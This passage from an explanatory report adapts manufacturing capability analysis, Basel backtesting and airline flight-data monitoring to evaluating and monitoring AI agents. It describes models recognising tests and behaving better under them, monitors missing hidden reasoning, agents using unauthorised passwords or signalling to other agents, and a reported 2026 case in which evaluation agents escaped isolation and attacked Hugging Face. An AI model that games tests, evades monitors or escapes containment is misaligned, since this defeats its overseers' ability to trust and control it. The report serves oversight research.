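C₀ is the original threshold and SE is the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated Cpk. k depends on the relative losses from approving a bad process and rejecting a good one. If the loss from approving a bad process is 19 times as large, the manufacturer should accept at most a 5% probability that the process is below the threshold, and k is 1.645. If it is 99 times as large, the limit is 1% and k is 2.326. With 32 measurements and at most a 5% chance of approving a process exactly at the threshold, their earlier paper calculates that the measured Cpk must be at least 1.62 instead of 1.33.

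AI evaluations with a pass mark have the same problem, whether or not they use Cpk. Suppose the company approves any version of the example agent that succeeds on at least 93% of 400 test tasks. A version with a true success rate of 93.5% is good enough but will fail the test about 30% of the time. A version with a true rate of 92% isn't good enough but will pass about 26% of the time. If its developer can take the test five times with fresh tasks and report only the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 78%.

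A margin reduces the risk from a single test, but it doesn't stop a developer from repeating the test until it passes. The company should fix the number of attempts in advance and require the developer to report all of them. It should also choose the margin according to how much harm a wrong approval could cause, which may be small for an agent that drafts internal notes and very large for one that can make payments.

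### Setting a limit for open-ended work

A manufacturer must show that its laboratory measures tablets accurately before it can check them against a specification limit. The cargo deck system comes close to this kind of measurement because an expert could calculate an acceptable range of free space for each image.

Most of what a general-purpose AI system produces has no agreed equivalent. If the example agent summarises a contract, one reviewer may accept a summary that omits a minor clause while another rejects it. If a stricter reviewer rejects four more tasks in every 100, the agent's measured success rate falls from 96% to 92%, and it fails instead of passing even though its work is the same. A larger test would estimate each reviewer's acceptance rate more precisely, but it would not resolve their disagreement.

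A company can reduce disagreement between reviewers by writing detailed rules for them and having several judge the same tasks. It could then report how much the success rate depends on the reviewer. Using an AI model as the judge is cheaper and often more consistent, but the model may repeatedly accept the same kind of mistake.

The choice of 93% also needs a reason. At 1,000 tasks a day, it permits 70 failures. That might be reasonable for sorting email, where a person can easily correct a mistake, but not for changing patients' medical records. Albertini and colleagues leave the choice to the people who need the system, who know their own costs but may give less weight to harm to others.

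### Severe failures hidden in an average

If the example agent succeeds on 96% of its tasks, it fails on about 40 a day. The success rate is the same whether all 40 failures are formatting mistakes or one of them deletes a customer's records, so any index based on that rate can't distinguish the two cases either.

The fraud detection system has a related problem, because its index measures only the share of frauds it catches. In the test, the system wrongly flagged 10,365 legitimate transactions, so more than half of its alerts were false. That may be acceptable among 109 million legitimate transactions, but the index of 1.98 doesn't take it into account. A system that flagged every transaction would catch all the frauds and get the highest possible index. The index also gives a missed fraud of $10 the same weight as one of $10,000.

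Drug manufacturers avoid this by measuring several properties separately. The FDA's guidance lists identity, strength, quality, purity and potency. A tablet with the right amount of the drug is still unacceptable if it contains a dangerous impurity. A company could likewise set separate limits for the example agent's formatting mistakes, incorrect records and unauthorized actions. Albertini and colleagues suggest focusing on the lowest of several indices, which would prevent a good result on formatting from hiding a bad one on unauthorized actions.

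But their index doesn't work for a failure that never occurs in the test. If the agent completes 50 tasks without an unauthorized action, every bootstrap sample also has a success rate of 100%, so the confidence interval has no width and the formula divides by zero. Fifty clean tasks are consistent with a failure rate of almost 6%, but a reader might conclude that the agent is perfect. For rare and severe failures, the company should use the rule of three or analyse the agent's safeguards.

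### Models that recognise tests

Capability analysis assumes that the samples come from the same process as the product people will use. An AI model can violate this assumption by recognising a test and behaving differently. This possibility led Apollo Research to distrust its own evaluations of Claude 4.6.

A simple calculation shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose that the example agent succeeds on 99% of tasks when it recognises a test and on 90% when it doesn't. If it recognises two-thirds of the test tasks, its measured success rate is:

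(2/3 × 99%) + (1/3 × 90%) = 96%

In real use, where it has no test to recognise, the agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, below the 93% limit. Under Albertini and colleagues' method, a test of 1,600 tasks would still give it an index of about 3.1, which they would rate as excellent. Adding more test tasks would raise the index further and make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

A tester can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare its behaviour with and without them. In this example, the comparison would reveal the gap if the agent always mentioned its suspicion. However, a model could recognise a test without writing that down, so the number of remarks is only a minimum for how often it recognises one. The tasks that prompt such remarks may also be harder or stranger than the rest, so a difference in results doesn't prove that recognition caused it.

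The nearest parallel in drug manufacturing is that staff might take more care over a batch if they know regulators will examine it. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to make qualification batches under normal conditions, with their usual procedures and staff. An AI developer could likewise test an agent with the company's real tools, ordinary files and typical requests. This is harder when the test involves a dangerous action, because the developer has to replace the real target with a harmless imitation, and the agent might notice the substitution.

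For ordinary tasks, the company could also check a random sample of the agent's real work. If the true success rate is 90%, a review of 400 tasks would very probably give a rate between 87% and 93%, which would show that the 96% from the test was too high. The company would learn this only after some real tasks had failed, so it would need to start with work where mistakes are easy to reverse.

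## Checking forecasts against outcomes with Basel backtesting

A company that reviews its agent's real work may find that the agent's test results were too optimistic. Banks routinely run this kind of check when they backtest their forecasts of trading losses. AI developers have recently begun checking forecasts of their models' behaviour in a similar way, with mixed results.

### How the Basel test works

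Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, the value at risk for the bank as a whole is the loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. The test has four steps:

1. At the end of each day, the bank's model calculates the value at risk for the next trading day.
2. A day later, the bank compares this figure with its result. A loss larger than the value at risk is an exception.
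3. The bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, or about a year.
4. The count places the model in a green, amber or red zone, which determines how the supervisor responds. Older versions of the rules call the middle zone yellow.

The bank counts exceptions twice, once using its actual result and once using a hypothetical one. The actual result includes trades made during the day, which the forecast could not cover. The hypothetical result is what the bank would have gained or lost by keeping the previous evening's investments unchanged. The larger count determines the zone. A day with missing figures also counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data.

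An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions in 250 days on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is:

P(k) = (number of ways to choose k days from 250) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

Adding these probabilities gives the chance of any given count or fewer. In the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the amber zone begins at the count where this cumulative probability reaches 95%, and the red zone where it reaches 99.99%:

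| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance of this many or fewer if the model is accurate | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Green | 8.11% | 1.50 |
| 1 | Green | 28.58% | 1.50 |
| 2 | Green | 54.32% | 1.50 |
| 3 | Green | 75.81% | 1.50 |
| 4 | Green | 89.22% | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 95.88% | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 98.63% | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 99.60% | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 99.89% | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 99.97% | 1.92 |
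| 10 or more | Red | 99.99% (for exactly 10 or fewer) | 2.00 |

### How often the test is wrong

A model's coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast. A model with 98% coverage produces exceptions twice as often as it should, but it has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone. The Basel Committee's figures show that the test is much better at catching larger errors:

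| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green | Chance of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 80.5% |

Starting the amber zone at four exceptions would reduce the chance that a model with 98% coverage stays green from 43.9% to 26.2%, but about a quarter of accurate models would then fail. Because no single cut-off avoids both kinds of error, the Committee uses three zones and treats the middle one as inconclusive. With 1,000 days of results, the chance that a model with 98% coverage stays green falls to about 10%, but collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank may have changed both its model and its investments.

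The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, the 2019 version of the rules, acknowledged that the test has limited power. The Committee still preferred a clear, imperfect standard to relying entirely on supervisors' judgement.

### The penalty and the burden of proof

Banks must hold capital, which is money from their owners and past profits that can absorb losses. For trading risk, supervisors multiply a measure of the bank's risk by a number that depends partly on its backtesting record. Under the 2019 rules the multiplier started at 3 and rose to between 3.40 and 3.85 in the yellow zone and to 4 in the red zone. It now starts at 1.5, and poor backtesting results can raise it to at most 2. The risk measure has also changed, and the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* chapter now uses expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, calculated for a period of market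 stress.

Under either version, five exceptions raise the multiplier by 13% and ten raise it by a third. If a bank's risk measure is $100 million, this part of its capital requirement rises from $150 million to $170 million after five exceptions and to $200 million after ten. The 13% increase would roughly correct the model's error. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage, and on a normal distribution the loss exceeded 1% of the time is about 13% larger than the loss exceeded 2% of the time.

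In the yellow zone, the 2019 guidance put the burden of proof on the bank, which had to show that its model was fundamentally sound or accept the higher multiplier. The current guidance omits this wording, but the rules still direct supervisors to impose the increase in this zone, and the bank must document and explain every exception. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the bank to use the model.

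The Committee's 2019 guidance distinguished several explanations for an exception. The most serious was a basic mistake, such as an overseas office reporting its investments incorrectly. The model might also be too crude for some investments, or the bank might have been unlucky. Supervisors could be more lenient about exceptions caused by an outbreak of market volatility that nearly every model had failed to predict.

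An AI developer would find it harder to give such explanations. A former chief regulator argues in the *Risk.net* article *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math* that banks can trace a failed backtest to a specific component, such as an outdated price series, and contrasts this with large language models. A developer that had to explain each exception might be able to name the document that confused its agent but not the part of the model that needs repair. Under the burden of proof used in banking, the developer would then have to accept the penalty.

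### Sixty days with the example agent

Suppose that a less reliable version of the example agent acts outside its permissions several times a day. Its developer forecasts an average of two failures a day, with a limit of six. If the failures are independent, the number on any day approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k failures) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Here λ is the average number of failures per day. With an average of two, the agent has more than six failures on 0.45% of days. Six is the lowest whole-number limit that keeps exceptions below 1% of days. An accurate forecast would produce about one exception in 250 days.

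If the true average is three, the agent exceeds the limit on 3.4% of days. The company should expect about eight exceptions in 250 days but only two in 60 days. Sixty days is about the time between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in 2026. For a period that short, the Committee's rule for setting boundaries would start the amber zone at two exceptions and the red zone at five:

| If the true average is three failures a day | After 250 days | After 60 days |
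|---|---|---|
| Expected exceptions | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Chance of green | 8% | 40% |
| Chance of amber | 59% | 55% |
| Chance of red | 33% | 5% |

If failures were 50% more frequent than forecast, a developer that replaces its model every 60 days would therefore have a 40% chance of finishing the test without a warning. It could continue the old count with the new model, but only to the extent that evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

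The company can learn much more from the same 60 days by counting every failure. The forecast implies 120 failures, while a true average of three a day implies 180. If the company rejects the forecast at 139 failures or more, it will reject an accurate forecast about 5% of the time and miss the higher average about once in 1,000 tests. The exception count performs worse because a day with six failures counts the same as a day with none.

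Daily limits still help detect failures that come in bursts. An agent could meet its forecast of 120 failures by having 60 on each of two days and none on the others, but those two days would count as exceptions and put the agent in the amber zone. The company should therefore check both the total and the daily limit.

A developer can also avoid exceptions by forecasting a limit of 50 failures a day. Banks have less reason to inflate their forecasts, because overstating risk usually raises the capital they must hold. An AI developer would need a similar reason to forecast honestly. For example, customers could refuse to give an agent sensitive work if its forecast failure rate was too high.

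### A Basel-style system for AI companies

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a detailed system for governing AI, based on financial regulation. Macro-prudential rules are meant to protect the whole financial system from risks that build up across many banks. Mehta wants similar protection against risks shared by several AI developers, such as a way to bypass safeguards that works on all their models. The proposal covers models that developers use internally, since these are often the most capable and the least regulated.

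Part of the proposal is a government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous capabilities and security failures. The other part uses three indicators to decide how strictly a developer must control a model:

- **Effective compute-at-risk** estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do. It is the computing power used in training, multiplied by scores from 0 to 1 for the model's autonomy and for its reach into other systems.
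- **Cumulative red-team hours** measures the effort spent on trying to make the model misbehave. An hour counts for less if the testers are not independent or have limited access to the model.
- **The alignment robustness score** measures, from 0 to 1, how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions.

Mehta's example is Model X, an invented research agent used by about 400 people inside a company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Assessors give it 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, but because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, they use the upper ends of their ranges, 0.85 and 0.25:

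effective compute-at-risk = 3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25

Testers have spent 1,680 hours on Model X. The company's own team did 1,200 of them, which count as only 360 because the team isn't independent. A national AI safety institute did 80 hours, which count as 32 because of its limited access. With this weighting, the full 1,680 hours count as 588.

| Indicator | Model X | Illustrative threshold | Result |
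|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | Strictest tier |
| Weighted red-team hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Alignment robustness score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Behaviour too inconsistent |

Mehta's equivalent of a bank's capital buffer is a set of restrictions on how the company uses the model. The company must limit Model X's network access and stop it from changing code that feeds into other systems until auditors have examined it. It can't give the model more users or tools, and it must arrange further independent testing. Requirements would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advance quickly, just as banks may have to hold more capital during a credit boom.

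Mehta calls the thresholds illustrative and reports no experiments. Developers might also manipulate the indicators, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions for their risk models. Basel rules limit the benefit of doing so by requiring the total from a bank's own models to be at least 72.5% of the total from a standard method. Mehta suggests publishing a standardised score beside each developer's own and letting outside auditors check how the developer chose its figures.

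Another weakness is that autonomy and reach are scored relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely used systems. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's autonomy score halves. Its effective compute-at-risk then falls to 3.2 × 10^25, below the threshold for the strictest tier, even though Model X is no safer. Scoring against fixed reference points would avoid this.

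Mehta borrows six mechanisms from Basel, including capital buffers, public disclosure and plans for shutting down a failing institution, but not the exception count. A bank can check its value at risk against the next day's trading results, but an effective compute-at-risk of 6.4 × 10^25 doesn't predict how many incidents will occur, so no outcome could show that it was wrong. Mehta proposes exercises to calibrate the indicators, but these mostly measure how quickly and effectively people respond to an incident. Forecasting studies by Anthropic and OpenAI compare predictions with later observations, but they don't count exceptions to a daily limit either. Counting exceptions is therefore not an established method for AI systems, although a developer could try it.

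### Forecasting rare answers at Anthropic

A model that behaves well on 1,000 test queries may still fail when it answers millions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to predict such failures from small tests. Because a model's answers to the same query vary, they estimated each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular harmful behaviour. A query that looks harmless after one attempt may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

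If a model answers 100,000 queries, each with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%. But some queries are much more dangerous than others, and a set larger than the developer's test set is likely to include worse ones than the developer has tested.

Jones and colleagues therefore look at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. They take the ten highest in the test, fit a trend and extend it. The trend has a simple form. Each time the number of queries is multiplied by ten, the logarithm of the highest expected probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that the worst query in 100 has a probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Their base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4, so the factor is two-thirds, and the next two logarithms are about −2.67 and −1.78:

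| Number of queries | Highest expected probability | Source in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which took less computation than generating and checking many answers.

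In one setting, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error equivalent to a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method of Jones and colleagues. For safety decisions, underestimating the risk less often is as important as having a smaller error.

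The forecasts were more accurate on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. For these questions, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions that told the model what kind of assistant to be. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average. They acknowledge that choosing an answer in an invented scenario may differ from taking the action.

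The "deployments" in these experiments were further samples from the same set of queries, not real use. The researchers changed the number of queries but not their kind, whereas real attackers adapt when an attempt fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports good forecasts from a similar test, which used 30% of 7,725 queries for evaluation and the other 70% for a simulated deployment. The deployment was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation, so it required much less extrapolation. The queries were also 25 paraphrases of each of 309 originals, so the two parts may have contained versions of the same questions.

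Both studies nevertheless extended a trend beyond the range used to fit it and measured whether it held there, which the RoMA case study of automatic braking did not do. A developer could do the same with real use by forecasting the worst query of the next month and checking the forecast when the month ends.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

OpenAI has come closer to a real backtest. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release. Their method has five steps:

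1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Use another AI model as a grader to estimate how often each kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

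The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations across several releases, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing prohibited sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. They finalised the forecasts before looking at the corresponding data from real use. However, they had changed their method after the model's release, so OpenAI did not have the forecasts in this form when it decided to release the model.

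The simulation correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was right in seven of them.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but a statistical test chosen in advance found no overall improvement. The assumption did well because many rates barely changed. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 cases. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

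The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the system that people used. They ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from the period when it was in use, so changes in what people asked could not explain any remaining difference from the real rate. The Basel test similarly separates two sources of error by calculating a bank's result as if its investments had not changed since the previous day. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

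Forecasts of this quality would often fail a Basel-style test. The average error across the GPT-5 models was a factor of 1.75. If the example agent's true failure rate were 1.75 times its forecast, it would average 3.5 failures a day and exceed its limit of six about 16 times in 250 days, which is far into the red zone. Forecasts that were too high would cause no exceptions, but users could not know in advance whether a forecast was too high or too low.

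The simulation largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional evaluations. The method is harder to apply to agents, whose actions depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI had another model imitate the responses of software tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. When the imitating model had copies of the files, past tool responses and read-only network access, a model trying to pick out the real session did no better than chance.

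Outsiders can't fully check these results because OpenAI holds the conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, which is still accurate enough for an outside auditor to make a rough estimate. The auditor would still need OpenAI's figures from after the release to check that estimate.

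### Failures that nobody counts

A bank usually knows its trading result the next day, and it calculates that result separately from the forecast. Some investments are hard to price, but the bank has to value them for its accounts anyway. An AI agent's failure may go unnoticed for months or forever. If the example agent fails three times a day and the company notices only two-thirds of the failures, it will count an average of two a day, as the developer forecast, and the wrong forecast will pass the backtest.

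OpenAI's method has a version of this problem because the same grader produces both the forecast and the measured outcome. If the grader misses half the cases both before and after release, the two rates can match even though both are half the true rate. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but they note that detecting deception often depends on reading the model's reasoning, which future models may hide.

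The example agent's company could estimate how many failures it misses by having people check a random sample of tasks the monitor accepted. When the company discovers an old failure, it should add it to the count for the day it happened, even if this turns a green result amber. It should also adopt the Basel rule on missing data and count any day without a complete log as an exception, so that a broken log doesn't make the agent look safer.

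### Exceptions with a shared cause

The probabilities in the Basel table assume that exceptions are independent. In its 2019 guidance, the Committee recognised that one sudden change in the markets could cause many exceptions. It allowed supervisors to treat ten such exceptions differently from ten separate incidents, but only in the most extraordinary circumstances. It otherwise required the automatic penalty, presumably because banks have an incentive to claim that their losses were extraordinary.

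Clustering also lets bad models pass. Suppose the example agent averages ten exceptions in 250 days, which corresponds to 96% coverage. If the exceptions are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of staying in the green zone. If they all come instead from ten-day attacks that begin at random, on average once in 250 days, there is about a 37% chance that no attack occurs in the period and the agent finishes in the green zone with no exceptions.

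A developer with 250 customers could collect 250 agent-days in one day, but if all the customers use the same model, one attack or faulty update could affect them together. The data would also reveal little about how the agents would perform under another day's conditions. The developer should therefore report the number of days tested and the number of separate causes behind the exceptions, along with the number of agents.

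### Severity and irreversible harm

A bank has one exception whether its loss exceeds a $10 million limit by one dollar or by $1 billion, though in its 2019 guidance the Committee told supervisors to worry more about losses far above the forecast. Expected shortfall partly compensates, because the capital requirement depends on how large the worst losses could be. An AI developer would need a similar addition. The example agent could have 500 failures on each of four days and stay in the green zone, even if one of those failures exposed every customer's medical records. As with capability indices, separate limits for each kind of harm would help, and the company should investigate the most serious failures individually.

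Capital can absorb a bank's loss because both are amounts of money, but it can't restore a patient's privacy or undo a physical injury. Mehta adds that a central bank can lend to banks in a crisis, but no institution could reverse the spread of a misaligned AI system. A fund for compensating victims would still be worthwhile, but the main protection has to be in place before harm occurs.

Even a bank in the green zone must hold capital, and the example agent should also have safeguards from its first day, such as backups and a limit on how many records it can change at once. In the amber zone the company could require human approval for sensitive tasks, and in the red zone it could withdraw the agent. Under Basel rules, an individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level can no longer use the bank's own model to calculate its capital. The company could similarly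 stop the agent from changing records but still let it read documents.

Waiting for exceptions is not acceptable for the most severe harms. Banks have a related problem when they calculate the risk that companies whose shares or bonds they hold will default. They must estimate a loss that they should exceed in only one year in 1,000, and the Basel Committee accepts that ordinary backtesting can't validate a model of such rare losses. It requires banks to rely more on indirect methods, including stress tests, and to consider events worse than any in the historical record. An AI developer should use these methods for catastrophic failures, and backtesting for failures common enough to count.

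## Observing systems in use with flight-data monitoring

An airline may go decades without a crash, so it has no crashes to backtest against. But some of its ordinary flights come closer to crashing than others, and airlines use flight-data monitoring to find those flights and learn from them. AI developers keep comparable records of what their agents do. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, investigators used such records to explain much of what had happened, but OpenAI had not used them in time to prevent the attack.

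### From one landing to a change in training

A modern airliner can record thousands of measurements throughout each flight, including speed, altitude, engine power and control positions. European rules require airlines to monitor this data for aeroplanes heavier than 27,000 kg, which include most passenger jets, according to EAFDM's *Good Practice on the Oversight of Flight Data Monitoring Programmes* (2015), a guide by European aviation authorities.

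Airlines look for unstabilised approaches, in which an aircraft nears the runway too fast, too high or not yet set up to land. The aircraft may then land hard or run off the end of the runway. Many airlines require crews flying in cloud to have the aircraft stable by 1,000 feet above the airport, and to abandon the landing and try again if it isn't.

Suppose an aircraft descending to land is still flying at 165 knots at a height where it should have slowed to 140. After it lands, the airline copies its data to a computer and checks it against preset rules. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), written by airline specialists, explains how to write these rules. Each rule specifies which part of the flight to search and what conditions count as an event. Here, the software might search the last 1,000 feet of the descent for any period of at least three seconds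 in which the speed was more than 20 knots too high. It then saves the data from around the event and grades the event's severity, for example as medium at 25 knots too fast and high at 35.

An analyst checks whether the exceedance was real. A sensor may have been faulty, or the software may have used the wrong aircraft weight and therefore the wrong target speed. The analyst discards the false events and looks for patterns in the rest.

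Suppose the airline finds this event on 1% of all its approaches, but on 12 of 400 approaches to one runway, where it would expect four. If the events are independent, 12 or more would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time, so something about that runway probably makes the event more likely.

The recordings may not reveal the cause. EOFDM's guide warns against drawing conclusions from flight data alone, because the data leaves out much of what affects a crew, such as distractions, workload and other traffic. The airline might learn from the crews that air traffic controllers keep aircraft high near that runway until late in the descent. It could then warn its pilots, have them practise the approach in a simulator and ask the controllers to let aircraft descend earlier. The next few months of data would show whether these changes had worked.

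The airline also needs data from enough of its flights. European airlines can get permission to design their own pilot training around what they learn from monitoring. According to EAFDM, they should first be collecting data from at least 60% of the relevant flights, and from 80% if they want to extend the programme.

### Protections for pilots

An airline could also use flight data to punish its pilots. Pilots who expected this would have reason to oppose the monitoring and to tell analysts little about what had happened. EU law therefore defines flight-data monitoring as the "proactive and non-punitive use" of data from routine flights.

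Airlines usually remove the pilots' names before analysts see the data. If an analyst needs to know more about a flight, a trusted gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, contacts the crew. The gatekeeper can find out who was flying but doesn't tell the managers. EOFDM warns that revealing a pilot's identity for purposes other than safety management can make people less willing to provide safety data.

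These protections have limits. EAFDM accepts that an airline may rely partly on flight data when deciding to punish a pilot in cases of gross negligence or a serious, continuing safety concern, but only after its safety manager has assessed the case. In the United States, the aviation regulator doesn't use data from approved programmes to penalise airlines or their staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

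Removing names also makes it easier for airlines to share data with competitors. American airlines have shared data through a national programme since 2007. An airline with too many fast approaches to one runway can find out whether other airlines have the same problem there. If they do, the cause is more likely to be the runway or its air traffic control than the airline's training.

### What preset limits miss

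A preset rule detects only the problems someone thought to look for. An aircraft may be slightly fast, slightly high and slightly late extending its flaps without crossing any limit, even though the combination is more dangerous than any one of these alone.

Anomaly detection instead looks for flights that differ from most others. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Clustering Method for Anomaly Detection in Flight Data*, turn each approach into a long list of numbers, x, which holds every measurement at every moment. Their software sorts past approaches into k groups of similar flights and calculates how well a new approach fits them:

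p(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + wₖgₖ(x)

Each g is a bell-shaped distribution that describes one group, and each w is the share of flights in that group. The software flags an approach if p(x) falls below a threshold. The airline sets this threshold by choosing what share of its past flights to treat as unusual. If it chooses 1%, the software will flag 1% of those flights however safe or dangerous they were, so safety experts still have to review the results.

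Earlier methods had to reprocess all the old data whenever new flights arrived, which is slow for an airline that analyses its data every month. Zhao and colleagues' method just updates the existing groups. In tests on three sets of simulated data and two sets of real flights, it produced groups similar to those from a standard method, with 57% to 99% less processing time and 91% to 95% less memory. These savings make anomaly detection more practical for airlines, but the figures don't measure how many hazards it finds that preset rules would miss.

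If a bad habit spreads slowly among an airline's pilots, updating the groups may lead the software to classify it as normal. Preset limits don't change with pilots' habits, so it makes sense to use both methods.

### Logs and limits for AI agents

The nearest AI equivalent of flight data is an action log, which records each request an agent receives and each tool it uses. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed such logs, along with identifiers showing who is responsible for each agent. Developers already keep logs, but agents often act on the internet without a reliable identifier. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. The attempts resembled activity Transluce had attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the lab couldn't confidently link them to any company, according to the Associated Press's *A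 Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

A company can search its logs for exceedances, as an airline does. For the example agent, it might start with four:

| Exceedance | Lower severity | Higher severity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to open a file outside its permissions | The permissions check blocks a single attempt | The agent keeps trying or gets in |
| The agent uses a password that nobody gave it | The password is for a test system | The password is for another company's system |
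| The agent changes many records in one task | More than 50 records | More than 500 records |
| The agent leaves instructions for other agents outside approved channels | No other agent responds | Other agents follow the instructions |

Blocked attempts are useful for detecting changes in an agent's behavior because they should be more common than successful ones. Suppose the example agent attempts 20 unauthorized actions for each one that succeeds. It then makes about 60 attempts a month, three of which succeed. If an update doubles both numbers, the company will almost certainly notice the increase from 60 attempts to 120. If the company counts only successes and investigates when there are seven or more in a month, it has a 39% chance of noticing the increase in the first month. This approach assumes that attempts and successes rise together, which the company would have to check.

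False alarms are a bigger problem for rules that require judgement. If a program wrongly flags 1% of the example agent's acceptable tasks, it will raise about ten false alarms a day, while the agent has one real failure every ten days. An analyst would have to dismiss about 100 false alarms for each real failure and might start dismissing alarms without checking them.

OpenAI already uses automatic triggers in a layered system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other AI models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the whole transcript to decide whether to alert a person. OpenAI applies the system to its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, to evaluations and to its employees' use of its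 coding agent.

Developers can also look for patterns across many users without reading individual conversations. Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio for this in 2024 and has used it to study how people use its models and to find coordinated misuse. An AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards groups that contain too few users. Clio resembles an airline's trend analysis, but it is poorly suited to finding a rare, serious failure because it discards small groups.

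Some researchers want AI systems to carry a flight recorder, which keeps a protected record for investigators to use after an accident. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed one for robots and other autonomous systems in 2017. International rules already require cars with automated lane-keeping to record when the system was in control. General-purpose AI agents have no standard recorder, so investigators have to rely on whatever records the developer chose to keep.

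### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of the activity.

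OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

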